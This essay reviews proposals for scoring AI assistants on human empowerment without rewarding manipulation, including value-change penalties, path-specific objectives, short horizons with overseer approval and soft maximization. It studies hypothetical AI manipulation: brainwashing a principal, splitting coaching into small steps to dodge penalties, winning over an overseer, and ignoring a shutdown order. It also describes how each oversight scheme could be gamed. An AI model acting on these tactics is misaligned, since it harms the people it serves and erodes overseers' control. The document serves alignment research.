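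Harms warns that the AI could also brainwash the principal into giving up any values they had come to hold because of its actions. After the tasting session, for example, the AI's score is 0.201. If it then manipulated Alice into losing her new interest in B while she kept her skill at ordering, her values would again match those she would have had without the AI. Similarity would return to 1, and the score would rise to 0.21.

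Byrnes suggests instead comparing the person's values with what they would conclude after ideal reflection. Moving someone toward those conclusions would count as advice, and moving them away as manipulation. The philosophy lesson could then raise the score. But Byrnes questions whether such reflection has a definite result, and whether an AI guided by it would accept correction today. Byrnes also doesn't know what reward or training environment would produce an AI with such an abstract motive.

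### Manipulation by other people

The null policy includes whatever other people would do to Alice in the AI's absence. Suppose advertisers would shift her preference for A from 90/10 to 50/50. If the AI blocks the advertisements, she stays at 90/10 instead of shifting to 50/50 as she would under the null policy, so similarity falls to 0.69. If the AI's other help adds 0.2 to her power, blocking the advertisements lowers its score from 0.20 to 0.14. The AI would block them only if doing so raised her empowerment by at least 44%.

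One of Harms's readers raised this objection and suspected that it would hold even if the principal asked for protection. If Alice asked and the AI refused, her orders would be somewhat less effective, which would lower her power, but the AI would weigh that loss against 31% of its score.

Harms agreed and thought the problem went further. The AI could not even let the principal use general tools it had provided, such as a fortress, to keep manipulators out. In an extreme case, it might manipulate the principal on behalf of the people who otherwise would have. For example, if the AI helped Alice move to a remote cottage, it could raise its score by reading the advertisements aloud to her.

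### Copying a replacement

The same reader asked what the world would look like if the AI followed the null policy, a question Harms had considered in the original essay. People would probably switch off an AI that did nothing and build another, and the replacement might change their values over the years. The real AI would then score higher if it made the same changes. If the replacement would have moved Alice from 90/10 to 50/50, the numbers are the same as for the advertisements, so the AI scores 0.14 for leaving her alone and 0.20 for copying the replacement.

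Harms adds that this pressure would reinforce itself. A replacement with the same objective would also gain by copying what it expected of its own replacement. An AI would therefore have reason to brainwash people or to refrain, depending on which it expected its successors to do, and the formula doesn't determine which expectation is right.

### Freezing for one moment

Harms proposes to shorten the comparison. The AI would compare the principal's values with what they would be if the AI froze only for the present moment and otherwise behaved as usual.

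To make this comparison well defined, Harms imagines an AI that flips a quantum coin every minute, with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance that the coin makes it do nothing for that minute. The AI's model of the world then includes these rare minutes of inaction, so the AI can predict what the principal would value during one.

This would let the AI build the fortress. Over many years, a principal protected by a fortress may develop very different values from those they would have had with no AI. But if the AI froze for one minute, the fortress would still stand and the principal's values would be almost the same as if the AI had kept working, so similarity stays close to 1.

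The change also helps with the other objections. Nobody replaces an AI because it paused for a minute, so there is no replacement to copy. Alice's tasting session has already happened whether or not the AI freezes now, so the AI no longer gains by reversing the session's effects. A minute of teaching usually changes a person's values only slightly, so the penalty is small.

But a minute of manipulation may also change Alice's values only slightly. KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change, so dividing a large change into many small ones reduces the total penalty. Suppose the AI moves Alice from 90/10 to 50/50 in 40 steps of one percentage point, and each step is compared with what would happen if the AI froze at that point. Similarity stays above 0.999 at every step. Even if the designer multiplied all 40 similarities together, the result would be about 0.99, compared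 with 0.6 for the same change measured against the null policy. The coaching would then score about 0.35, far above the 0.20 for honest help.

An influence that takes longer than a minute to work could avoid the penalty entirely. If the AI gives Alice a book that changes her mind over a month, freezing the AI during any later minute doesn't change what she values. Harms's defense of the fortress relies on the same fact, that a brief freeze leaves slow changes in place.

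A longer freeze would catch more of this slow influence. But if the AI compared Alice's values with what they would be after a month without it, the comparison would again include a month of advertising, so blocking the advertisements would again lower the score. Any freeze long enough to detect slow manipulation by the AI would also penalize the AI for preventing equally slow manipulation by others.

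Harms would combine the brief freeze with an objective that gives most weight to the principal's power in the present. An AI whose objective counted only the current minute would have no reason to spend 40 minutes coaching Alice to increase her power afterward. But Harms thinks this may be too extreme and suggests spreading the weight over a short period, which would restore some of that incentive. Harms also suggests an additional penalty for manipulating past and future versions of the principal.

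Another reader raised the concern with Harms that an AI focused only on serving the principal of the present might modify itself to keep serving today's version of the principal in the future. Harms expects a corrigible AI to point out this possibility and ask whether the principal wants to fix it. In the formula, the outcome depends on what the AI can infer from an order about the person who gives it. If almost everyone who would say "make paperclips" values nothing but paperclips, the AI might take the order as a reason to lock itself into making them. Harms agrees that this would be a problem.

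### A normal amount of influence

Another reader suggested that the amount of influence allowed should depend on the instruction. Someone who says "teach me about philosophy" expects the lessons to affect their views somewhat. The AI should neither avoid changing their mind nor steer them with subtly chosen explanations. It could consider the simple ways of carrying out the instruction, estimate how much each would affect the principal's values, and prefer one with a typical effect. If it was considering an option that might influence the principal more or less than they wanted, it would ask. The reader also wanted to exempt actions that plainly protect the principal's safety or ability to communicate.

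This amounts to replacing the null policy with an ordinary way of doing the task. Suppose Alice asks the AI to introduce her to dish B, and an ordinary introduction would move her from 90/10 to 70/30. With 70/30 as the comparison, an introduction that has this effect has a similarity of 1. One so dull that she stays at 90/10 has a similarity of 0.89, and one so slanted that she ends up at 50/50 has a similarity of 0.92. The AI therefore has a reason to give an ordinary introduction, although under this measure it would lose slightly less by giving the slanted one than the dull one.

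Harms found the idea promising but worried about the details. Suppose a propagandist gives resources to any AI that brainwashes its principal into holding certain values. The AI could then use the allowance that came with "teach me about philosophy" to make a deal with the propagandist. If the propagandist paid the AI to move Alice from 90/10 to 70/30, similarity would be 1, just as for an ordinary lesson. But the payment could also increase Alice's power, so the AI would prefer the deal to the ordinary lesson.

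The reader replied that both the kind and the amount of influence should be typical of the task. The AI should also tell the principal about the benefits and harms it foresees. Once the principal has agreed, effects that the AI thought too trivial to mention should have very little influence on what it does. But the reader was not sure that the AI should refuse the propagandist instead of telling the principal about the offer. If an insurance company offered to pay a smoker to quit, the smoker might welcome both the money and the change.

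Asking the principal brings consent into the objective, which the comparison with the null policy doesn't do. But the designer still has to define what is ordinary for each instruction, and once AI systems do most of the teaching, an ordinary lesson will be whatever they usually teach. An AI might also encourage requests that allow it to affect the principal's values more. If Alice orders soup, the AI has almost no license to affect her values, so it could gain by getting her to ask for a philosophy course.

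Seth Herd, who works on AI systems that follow instructions, would let the principal decide more of the balance between information and protection from manipulation. In his view, a corrigible AI does what its principal currently wants, so if the principal wants both, the AI should work out what mix they would like.

Harms disagrees and gives the example of someone who wishes on Monday that they would want to exercise on Tuesday, but doesn't trust an AI to rearrange their neurons. An AI that pursued what this person wanted might rearrange them anyway. Harms thinks the AI should follow the person's instructions and not act on the wish, even if the distrust is unjustified. Herd replies that such a person both wants and doesn't want the manipulation, so the AI should ask them instead of guessing.

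A reader also questioned Harms's alternative of training an AI on well-chosen examples. The reader objected that the examples could mix many different ideas of manipulation, so the AI would learn a reasonable one only by luck. Harms proposed starting with a small set of familiar tasks and uncontroversial examples, identifying as completely as possible what manipulation would look like in those tasks, and training the AI to be passive everywhere else. Developers would then allow more kinds of action one at a time. Harms expects an early system to draw many wrong lessons from its examples, but hopes careful training would make it err on the side of doing too little.

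## Third repair: weaken the AI's reason to steer preferences

A value-change penalty gives the AI a stake in what Alice wants, because it loses points whenever her values differ from what they would have been without it. Another approach is to make the AI's score independent of her values, so that changing them neither raises nor lowers it.

### Leaving some effects out of the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world *delicate* if its good states are hard to identify and deliberately influencing it can easily cause harm. A person's political beliefs are one example. The designer marks the delicate part on a causal graph, and the AI's score counts only the effects of its actions that don't pass through that part.

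On Alice's graph, the delicate part is her values. The AI's policy can affect her dinner by changing what she wants, by changing how she acts on what she wants, or by changing what happens after she orders. The repair cuts the arrow from the policy to her values, along with any detour, such as closing a restaurant she would have come to love. Everything else stays, including the arrow from her values to her orders. The calculation has four steps:

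1. Choose a default policy, such as doing nothing.
2. Predict what Alice's values would be under the default.
3. Predict what would happen under a candidate policy, but use the values from step 2 wherever her values affect anything.
4. Score the result.

When power is averaged over the actual distribution and Alice would prefer dish A with 90% probability under the default, an obedient kitchen scores 0.18. Making her undecided would raise the ordinary score to 0.5, but the path-specific score would stay at 0.18 because step 3 restores the default 90%. Better service still raises the path-specific score, since a kitchen that gets only three in four orders right scores 0.09.

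Farquhar and colleagues prove that the modified graph contains no path from the AI's decision through the delicate part to the score, so the AI has no incentive to control that part. The objective subtracts the default's result from the candidate's. The default's result is the same for every candidate, so the AI can't gain by making it worse, whereas it could gain by lowering Harms's baseline term.

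The repair also avoids several of the penalty's side effects. The AI can block advertisements without losing points, because the score uses the same values whether or not the advertisements reach Alice. It can teach her philosophy, and it gains nothing by reversing the effects of the tasting session.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the resulting behavior with an agent that tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10 points. An agent that evaluates its plans as if the person will stay put takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river anyway, for instance because the agent sometimes acts at random and pushes them in by accident, this second agent takes the short path.

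They want the agent to adapt in this way. An assistant that did the same would serve the tastes Alice has now instead of holding her to old ones. But if it had carelessly made her love the easiest dish, it would also benefit from the accident and have no reason to correct it.

### Changing values by accident

An AI that is indifferent to Alice's values will change them whenever doing so comes with something it wants. In the coaching case, honest help cuts her ordering mistakes to 20%, while coaching cuts them to 5% but leaves her evenly split between A and B. Step 3 evaluates an imaginary Alice who has her new skill and her old tastes. With an obedient kitchen, the path-specific score is 0.108 for honest help and 0.162 for coaching, so the AI coaches her.

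Carroll and colleagues group this proposal with their natural shifts reward, which rates outcomes by the values a person would have had without the AI. But the natural shifts reward replaces only the ratings, while a path-specific score also replaces the values behind the person's actions. If the AI is scored on how often Alice gets what she would have wanted without it, replacing only the ratings gives coaching 0.5, because the real Alice now orders A only half the time. Honest help scores higher, at 0.8. The path-specific version gives coaching 0.95. Replacing only the ratings gives the AI a reason to keep Alice acting on her old values, which protects her here but can also hold her back. The path-specific version removes that reason, and both effects with it.

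Accidents can also recur. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist but would lose interest if the system left him alone for a day. With doing nothing as the default, the system rates today's action by his present values, which favor showing him the theories by 100 to −100. It rates tomorrow's action by the values he would have after a day without the theories, so it plans to stop tomorrow. But showing him the theories today keeps him interested, so tomorrow the same calculation leads the system to show them again. The system keeps him a conspiracy theorist indefinitely, although it gains nothing from his being one.

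For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues also require the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions. But a designer can only disprove stability, by finding a counterexample. As a plausible counterexample, they suggest that the content that most interests someone with a certain worldview might also radicalize them.

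Their main experiment shows this limit. They took the simulated news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, in which an outer loop copies the most successful systems, and changed the loop to score each system as if users' preferences had developed without that system. Preferences drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But preferences still drifted, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations moved preferences somewhat, and an accurate recommender moves them faster because it shows people the same topics more often.

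Krueger and colleagues had tried a different remedy, moving each learner to a new group of users at every step. In the later experiment, this method reduced the drift at first but eventually increased it, because switching groups also made the recommendations more accurate.

The method is also hard to apply, because the designer must decide what counts as delicate, draw the graph, and observe at least part of a person's values. Predicting those values under the default requires a good simulation. Where none exists, Farquhar and colleagues suggest using a rule for how such values usually develop, or treating them as fixed at their present state if they change little. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't reveal the path-specific effect, because nobody can both receive the AI's help and keep the values they would have had without it.

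### Serving the principal of the present

An AI can gain from changing Alice's values only if its objective still counts the score when the change raises it. Harms's proposal for "being present" therefore gives most weight to the principal's power now.

"Now" is hard to define because a policy covers every situation the AI might meet, on any date. Harms therefore treats the AI as a machine that must infer the time from clocks and memories. If Monday and Tuesday look identical to it, it must behave the same way on both. The score then weights each moment by the probability the AI assigns to that moment being the present. An AI with a reliable clock puts nearly all the weight on today's Alice, while one unsure of the date divides it among Alice on several possible dates.

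This limits whose power counts, but not how far ahead the AI plans. Harms lets people value outcomes at any time, so if Alice orders a garden for next spring, the AI can work on it for months. The AI has no reason to make next month's Alice easier to serve, but it may have a reason to stop her from changing her mind.

Suppose Alice chooses between a garden and a lawn, with equal weights in the reference distribution, and there is a 30% chance that she will later reverse her choice. Her present order then determines the outcome 70% of the time, and her present power is 0.2. Making sure that she never reconsidered would raise her present power to 0.5, so the AI would treat her future self as an obstacle to her present one. Harms suggests an extra penalty for manipulating future versions of the principal, which would address this but bring back the difficulties of a penalty.

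### Shortening the horizon

A designer can go further and count only near-term outcomes. Carroll and colleagues note that earlier researchers disagreed about whether this helps, and they identify three effects that explain the disagreement.

A short horizon prevents an AI from learning influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out. It also makes slow influence less worthwhile. Suppose five evenings of coaching, during which the AI scores zero, would make Alice undecided and raise the AI's score from 0.18 to 0.5 on every later evening. The coaching raises the AI's total score only if its horizon is at least eight evenings, including the five spent coaching.

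But a short horizon can also leave out later losses that would deter the AI from influencing preferences. Suppose the AI could leave Alice torn between dishes tonight by showing her contradictory reviews just before she orders, and that she would then stop using it. If it counts only tonight, it shows her the reviews, because showing them scores 0.5 and not showing them scores 0.18. If it counts three evenings, showing them tonight still scores 0.5, but never showing them scores 0.54. With a fixed end date, it would still show them on the last evening.

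Carroll and colleagues' example is clickbait, which gets a user's attention now but makes them trust the recommendations less later. A system that plans only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead doesn't. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Since each kind of influence has its own timing, they conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

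They also warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. For example, Krueger and colleagues scored their learners only on the current prediction, but the outer loop still led the learners to influence later predictions.

A short horizon also rules out useful plans, such as teaching Alice to cook when the lessons spoil a few dinners. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", describes a way to recover some of them. At each step, the AI maximizes only the sum of its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how much its action improves future prospects. An overseer who sees the point of cooking lessons can reward each one. Five evenings of coaching that confuse Alice bring no reward unless the overseer approves of them too, so the AI has no reason to learn long schemes that the overseer doesn't understand.

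*MONA* presents this as trading multi-step exploits for one-step exploits, which are easier to address. With an assistant, the remaining one-step exploit is to influence the overseer. If Alice rates each evening after talking to the AI, it can gain by winning her over during the conversation, so the rater should be someone the AI hasn't influenced. The AI will also miss good plans whose value the overseer can't see.

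### Pursuing the score less hard

Heitzig and Potham leave the incentives in place but make the AI follow them less strictly. Their AI chooses each action with a probability proportional to

2^(βᵣ · Q)

where Q is the long-term score, in bits, that it expects from the action. With βᵣ at 1, each additional bit doubles the probability. They call this *soft maximization*.

Suppose 99 honest actions each have a Q of 4 bits, and one manipulative action has a Q of 5. A strict maximizer always manipulates. The soft maximizer manipulates 2% of the time if βᵣ is 1, 24% if it is 5, and 91% if it is 10. At a low βᵣ, an error in the formula or in the AI's model of the world is therefore much less likely to determine what the AI does. But if Alice faces even a 2% risk every evening, the AI has about an 86% chance of manipulating her at least once in 100 evenings, and a single success may change her values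 permanently.

Soft maximization also depends on how many actions of each kind there are. An AI might have one plain way to answer a question and 99 ways to slant the answer. If each slanted answer scores one bit less than the plain one, a strict maximizer always answers plainly, but a soft maximizer with βᵣ at 1 slants its answer 98% of the time. At a βᵣ of 10, this falls to about 9%. Heitzig and Potham describe the choice of βᵣ as a trade-off for a related reason: a low value makes the AI more likely to take actions that are harmful by its own score.

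Delay doesn't weaken the incentive either. Delaying the results of all actions by the same amount lowers every Q equally, which leaves the ratios between the action probabilities unchanged. Heitzig and Potham want this property because it keeps the AI from discounting harm to people's power in the distant future. But it also means the AI prefers manipulation to honest help as strongly when both would take effect in ten years as when both would take effect tomorrow.

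### Caring whether people understand

A path-specific score that protects only Alice's values can still reward the AI for deceiving her, because her beliefs affect outcomes through her actions. The designer can remove this reward by marking her beliefs as delicate too, but that also removes the AI's reward for telling her the truth.

Byrnes objects to this kind of indifference in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He finds the idea of an AI that offers information without trying to move people toward any particular desire appealing. But he thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover surprising truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people, which it can't do well without caring whether they understand. Byrnes wants an AI that behaves like "a disagreeable nerd", noticing where people are confused and planning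 how to correct them. Such planning aims to change people's beliefs and so, in his view, their desires too.

The best reply comes from a reader who proposes that the AI should try to make people fully understand its evidence and arguments, but not try to affect what they finally conclude. Suppose an assistant discovers from complicated statistics that Alice's favorite dish reacts badly with her new medicine. It can recite the finding, explain it patiently with examples, or tell her a frightening story:

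| Approach | Chance that she understands | Chance that she stops ordering the dish |
|---|---|---|
| Recite the finding | 30% | 30% |
| Explain it patiently | 90% | 70% |
| Tell a frightening story | 20% | 95% |

An AI whose reward doesn't depend on her beliefs has no reason to prefer any of these. An AI rewarded when she gives up the dish tells her the story. If it is rewarded for her understanding of the risk instead, it explains patiently and stops once she can describe the risk correctly, even if she still orders the dish.

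This reply answers Byrnes's point about clarity, but it has a drawback in the cases he cares about most. The reader accepts that if people understand a strong argument that an AI is unsafe and dismiss it out of bias, the AI would not try to work around the bias. Another comment gives a reason this restraint may be worth having. A sincere believer in a conspiracy theory also wants to set people straight and may feel just as sure as Byrnes's nerd, and an AI that pushes for its conclusions does more damage when it is wrong.

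The designer still needs a test of understanding that people can't pass by repeating phrases the AI taught them. The AI could also choose which arguments to explain, so the test should cover the best objections. And a person who understands something new may come to want different things, which the score neither rewards nor prevents.

Another reader would let an AI influence beliefs only in permitted ways. It could answer the questions people ask without considering what they will do with the answers. It could sometimes raise a concern unprompted, provided it did so openly. For example, if it disagreed with a draft of the rules for its own behavior, it could leave a note with its reasons, but it should not frame the discussion to get different rules. The reader concedes that these limits would make some explanations worse, and shares Byrnes's worry that an AI with strong goals of its own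 would gradually weaken such guidelines.

| Variant | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific score, values marked as delicate | Gains that come through changed values | Accidental changes, and gains from false beliefs | No credit for help that works by changing what someone wants |
| Path-specific score, beliefs marked too | Gains from deception as well | Accidental changes to values and beliefs | No reason to explain anything |
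| Weight on the present principal | Reason to make the principal easier to serve later | Reason to stop the principal from reversing today's orders | No preparation for later orders unless today's principal wants it |
| Short horizon for outcomes | Influence that is slow to work or to pay off | Quick influence with delayed costs | No long-term plans |
| Short horizon with an overseer's approval | Long schemes that the overseer doesn't endorse | Winning the overseer over in a single step | No plans whose value the overseer can't see |
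| Soft maximization | Near-certain use of a rare exploit | The incentive itself, and manipulation that can take many forms | More poor choices, including harmful ones |
| Reward for understanding, not for conclusions | Reason to push people toward a conclusion | One-sided choice of arguments, and coaching for the test | People may dismiss true warnings |

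## Judging whether an influence on preferences was manipulation

Suppose Alice takes philosophy lessons from her assistant and loses her taste for meat. Harms's value-change penalty is the same whether a good argument changed her mind or constant flattery did, so a penalty large enough to deter flattery also deters teaching. A fixed reference distribution alone deters neither. A designer who wants something in between, such as an allowance for an ordinary amount of influence, needs a way to tell good influence from bad.

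### Why manipulation may have no exact definition

Byrnes doubts that a precise test for manipulation exists. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he argues that our idea of manipulation rests on an intuition about free will. We tend to trace people's actions back to an uncaused self that wants things. If someone lies to Alice about what a button does and she presses it, her action seems to trace back through her to the liar's will, so we say the liar manipulated her.

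But everything in a brain has a cause. An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, which makes people hungry, and someone who knows this may feel partly controlled by it. The better an observer can predict a person, the less of that person's behavior seems to come from free will. Suppose an assistant can predict that Alice will become a vegetarian if she reads one essay, keep eating meat if she reads another, and give up meat next year if she reads neither. Whatever the assistant does, it is choosing her conclusion, and it can't use the intuition to determine which choice would respect her will.

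Byrnes expects a capable AI to develop concepts that match the world. A desire not to manipulate people would then constrain it less as its model of them improved. He finds the human precedent discouraging, because people who get good at changing what others want mostly use the skill and call it inspiration or leadership. An AI with a long-term goal and a desire to follow social norms might likewise shift the norms toward its goal while regarding this as helpful advice.

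His current guess is that manipulation, empowerment and corrigibility have no exact definition, or at least none that is useful for alignment. He is working on AI modeled on the human brain and takes no position on language models.

### Vingean agency and self-empowerment

Byrnes reviews the existing proposals, including comparison with the null policy, ideal reflection, and indifference to what people end up wanting. Two others try to find a sound concept of manipulation that is close to the intuitive one.

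The first comes from Abram Demski's *Vingean Agency* (2022). A novice watching a chess grandmaster can't predict the next move but can predict that the grandmaster will win. Demski calls this combination of predictable ends and unpredictable means *Vingean agency*, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict anyone smarter than oneself. It doesn't require an uncaused will, because the unpredictability depends on the observer. But it disappears once the observer understands more than the person observed, so a very capable AI would see none in Alice.

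A reader of Demski's essay suggested that an AI could judge Alice's agency from the viewpoint of a less informed observer, even if it could predict her actions itself. Similarly, the density of helium explains why a balloon rises, even though someone with enough computing power could predict the same thing from the individual molecules. That answers the worry about prediction, but Byrnes also objects that Vingean agency identifies people who pursue goals effectively, regardless of how they came to have those goals. If an AI brainwashes him into wanting paperclips and he then devises a clever plan to make them, he still has Vingean agency.

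The second proposal, from Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), is that a designer could make an AI altruistic by taking the method it uses to estimate its own power and applying it to other people's future states instead. Cannell expects any capable AI to need such an estimate, because knowledge, wealth and health help with almost any long-term goal. Cannell also expects it to need models of other people, which it will base at first on its model of itself. A selfish AI would also have to overcome any difficulty in defining power.

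Byrnes took this to mean that an AI would learn from its own case what being free of manipulation is, and apply that to people. He doubts this would work. An AI that wants paperclips would resist changes to its goal only because they would lead to fewer paperclips. People are still finding out what they want, and they object to manipulation partly because they have a preference about how they find out. The AI would have no such preference to generalize from.

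Cannell replied that this was not his argument, and that the passage Byrnes had quoted was about technical problems with the formula. For example, channel capacity counts every sequence of keystrokes a person could type, including one that would unlock billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, even though the person has no way of finding it. Cannell also agrees that an AI that seeks only its own power would be dangerous. But he concedes that empowering people is not the same as not manipulating them. He says manipulation might sometimes be the best way to increase a person's long-term potential, and he compares this to parents and children. He thinks every approach to alignment faces this trade-off. So a designer can't expect a measure of power to show whether an influence was manipulation.

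Other proposals fail for simpler reasons. A limit on an AI's overall impact would discourage it from changing people's goals, since such changes have large effects, but it would also discourage good advice with equally large effects. Game theory can explain why societies punish deceivers, but it usually takes people's goals as given.

### What the replies rescue

Harms agrees with Byrnes that an AI could warp someone's values by telling them a series of true facts, but distinguishes values from plans. Harms once learned on the way home that an accident had closed the road through a small town, and took a detour. The news changed Harms's plan for getting home but not how Harms judged any outcome. Under the value-change penalty, an AI could freely report that a road or a store is closed. The penalty would discourage it from telling intense stories about the suffering of pigs that changed how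 much Harms cares about pigs, unless the stories were needed to offset some other influence.

Byrnes still can't use the distinction, because the methods he is exploring can give an AI only simple, concrete goals. A designer without that limitation could use it to judge many everyday cases, but not a philosophy course, which people often take partly to find out what they should care about.

Another commenter described deception without mentioning free will. The AI says something false or incomplete, the person predictably forms a wrong belief, and the person then acts on it in a way that serves the AI's preferences. A third argued that an exact concept probably exists, because a mind that solves problems by dividing them into parts needs some way to stop the process working on one part from taking over the others. Whatever stops it would be a kind of non-manipulation, though the commenter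 admitted that this doesn't show what the concept is. Byrnes replied that people seem to manage by keeping the larger goal in the back of their minds, which suggests only that an AI should do the same with its supervisor's wishes.

Byrnes's argument is strongest against definitions of manipulation that depend on where a decision ultimately came from. It is much weaker against definitions that depend on whether the AI chose its words for their effect on someone's values, or on what the person would have chosen with more information. Even an AI that could predict Alice perfectly might pass or fail either test.

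### Four criteria and a philosophy course

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four axes along which definitions of manipulation vary: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The paper doesn't combine the axes into a single definition, but a designer can use them to examine a particular case.

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to teach her philosophy, and after ten lessons on ethics she stops eating meat. Her kitchen always gets vegetable orders right but mixes up beef and chicken orders half the time. The assistant's score is Alice's local power, measured by her own ratings. If her favorite changes from beef to vegetables, the score rises from 0.17 to 0.67, just as it did when a cake lover became a pizza lover.

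The assistant has an *incentive* to get Alice to change her favorite, since it gains half a point when she does. It has the same incentive whether it teaches an even-handed course or a slanted one, so this axis can't distinguish the two courses. A system can also manipulate without any incentive in its objective. For example, language models learn from novels and web pages that contain manipulation, so Carroll and colleagues recommend looking at the whole training setup.

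A system has *intent*, in their sense, if one can understand it as planning how its behavior will affect some objective. They suggest looking for intent by changing how a system's actions affect the world and checking whether its behavior adapts. In Alice's case, a designer could improve the kitchen's handling of meat, make its vegetable orders unreliable, and let the assistant learn about these changes. If the reading list then shifts toward defenses of eating meat, the assistant was probably choosing texts for their effect on her preferences.

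But a strict definition of intent excludes side effects. Henry Ashton, one of the coauthors, proposes that a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees causing it and benefits from it. The AI that coached Alice to make fewer ordering mistakes did not intend to replace her values by that definition, since it gained nothing from the replacement itself.

*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it has been persuaded, while someone who knows and doesn't agree has been coerced. Manipulation therefore seems to require some ignorance on the person's part. Alice knows that philosophy may change her views, but not that the assistant picks readings with the kitchen in mind. How much she would need to know about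 the assistant's training and methods before its influence stopped being covert is unclear. Asking her whether she noticed any influence is also unreliable, because the question may prompt her to say yes.

The last axis is *harm*. One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss compares how well off the person is with how well off they would have been without the action. The course took away a favorite food if judged by Alice's old values, but stopped her from doing something wrong if judged by her new ones. Someone has to decide which values count, and the researchers expect such decisions to be politically contentious in realistic cases. The table compares two courses that both end with Alice giving up meat.

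| Axis | Even-handed course | Slanted course |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Present | Present |
| Intent | Readings stay the same when the kitchen changes | Readings follow the kitchen |
| Covertness | Alice knows how the assistant picks readings | Alice thinks it picks the best arguments on each side |
| Harm | Depends on whose values count | The same, and she hasn't heard the best objections |

A designer can check for the incentive before building the system, but must test for intent and covertness on the finished system and its users. Some proposals avoid these difficulties by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a program that orders math exercises so that students learn more would then count as manipulative, even though it would be useless if it didn't influence them.

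*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) defines manipulation without requiring intent, partly because it is so controversial whether AI systems have intentions. On this account, a statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have all the relevant information and enough time to think. Researchers can at least approximate these conditions with real people, unlike the conditions for ideal reflection.

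For example, a designer could give one group of students the assistant's ethics course, and give another group the same course plus the best objections and two weeks to consider them. If half of the first group gave up meat but only a fifth of the second endorsed doing so, the course would probably be manipulative. If the figures were about equal, the course would pass the test. By the same test, an assistant that exaggerates the benefits of exercise manipulates anyone who would have declined if they had known the facts, even if the pressure is well-meant and exercise would be good for them. The test's weak point is the choice of "relevant information", since an AI that helped compile the objections could slant those too.

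### Learning from clear cases

Instead of a formula, Harms proposed training an AI on uncontroversial examples, but a reader worried that these could mix different ideas of manipulation. The four axes show how this could happen. Suppose one person labels influence as manipulation when it is covert, and another does so when it is harmful. They agree that a hidden slant that hurts Alice is manipulation and that an open lesson that helps her is not. They may disagree about making organ donation the default on a form, which raises registrations because few people bother to change a default. The first person may call this manipulation, while the second sees a benefit. An AI trained only on cases where the two agree could learn either rule. Cases like organ donation would distinguish the rules, but a dataset of uncontroversial examples leaves them out. A designer could reduce the problem by asking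 for a separate label on each axis and then deciding which axes should count.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay thinks human judgment calls would give decent results without an exact definition of manipulation. Byrnes worries that an AI could gradually shift the judgments it is supposed to follow. If assistants persuade most people that slanted lessons are normal, labelers will then mark such lessons as normal too.

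Demski tries to deal with this in *Legitimate Deliberation* by asking which changes of opinion are *legitimate*. People usually have reason to trust their future opinions, because they will know more by then. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made such trust a principle of rationality, but it has exceptions, such as opinions formed while drunk or exhausted. Many people expect they would enjoy heroin and want more, but avoid it because they don't consider that change legitimate. An AI that trusted all future feedback might manipulate people into approving of what it had done. Demski would train the AI to disregard feedback it had obtained by manipulation, so that it would gain nothing by manipulating people.

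This still requires the AI to recognize manipulation. Demski lists dozens of features that can make reasoning trustworthy and assumes no simple theory covers them all, so people and AI systems would have to keep refining the concept together. He hopes a roughly correct version would improve with correction, but warns that ruling out many methods of manipulation while missing a few could be catastrophic.

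### Asking the principal

A designer can also let people decide which influences they accept. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a social network could ask its users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. The earlier question matters more when the influence is strong because, as Byrnes notes, a brainwashed person will be happy about having been brainwashed.

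Asking for consent in advance has limits too. One commenter argued that consent turns manipulation into therapy or coaching. Another replied that some people who agree to therapy or coaching later feel manipulated by the therapist or coach. People who agree expect the changes to be good, but they don't approve in advance of everything the therapist or coach might do.

Asking someone whether they want their preferences changed needs to cover methods as well as results. In Harms's example, a person wishes on Monday to want exercise on Tuesday, but not by having their neurons rearranged. They would say yes if asked only whether they want to become keen on exercise, but if asked about methods, they might accept reminders and arguments and refuse any direct change to their brain. Herd's solution was for the AI to ask, but Harms doubts that an AI that serves people's wants can limit itself to asking.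 It might treat a diary entry as evidence of what a person wants, or read their desires directly from their brain. Once it was confident that it knew the person's wants better than they did, it could also ignore an order to shut down.

A person might approve reminders after careful thought on Monday, then cancel them on Tuesday. An AI that keeps sending them is enforcing an old preference, but one that always follows the latest answer can gain by talking the person into wider permission. Another commenter described, with low confidence, a proposal in which the AI would act only if the person's possible future selves, including those who would exist if it had acted differently, approved on the whole. For example, an irresistible advertisement for paperclips would win over everyone who saw it, but most of the possible selves would not have seen it and would reject it once an honest AI told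 them what it led to. The result depends on how much weight each possible self gets, and the commenter expects the method to fail for extremely capable AI if all those selves are human.

A simpler suggestion is to tell the AI not to do anything you would consider manipulation, and to report anything you might object to. If it slightly preferred a future full of pink ponies and kept describing such futures attractively, it would have to tell you, and you could tell it to stop. A skeptic replied that the AI would look for influence you wouldn't classify as manipulation, or arrange for you never to ask. The commenter who made the suggestion answered that an AI that really wanted to follow the instruction would use its full intelligence to detect manipulation, not to get around the rule.

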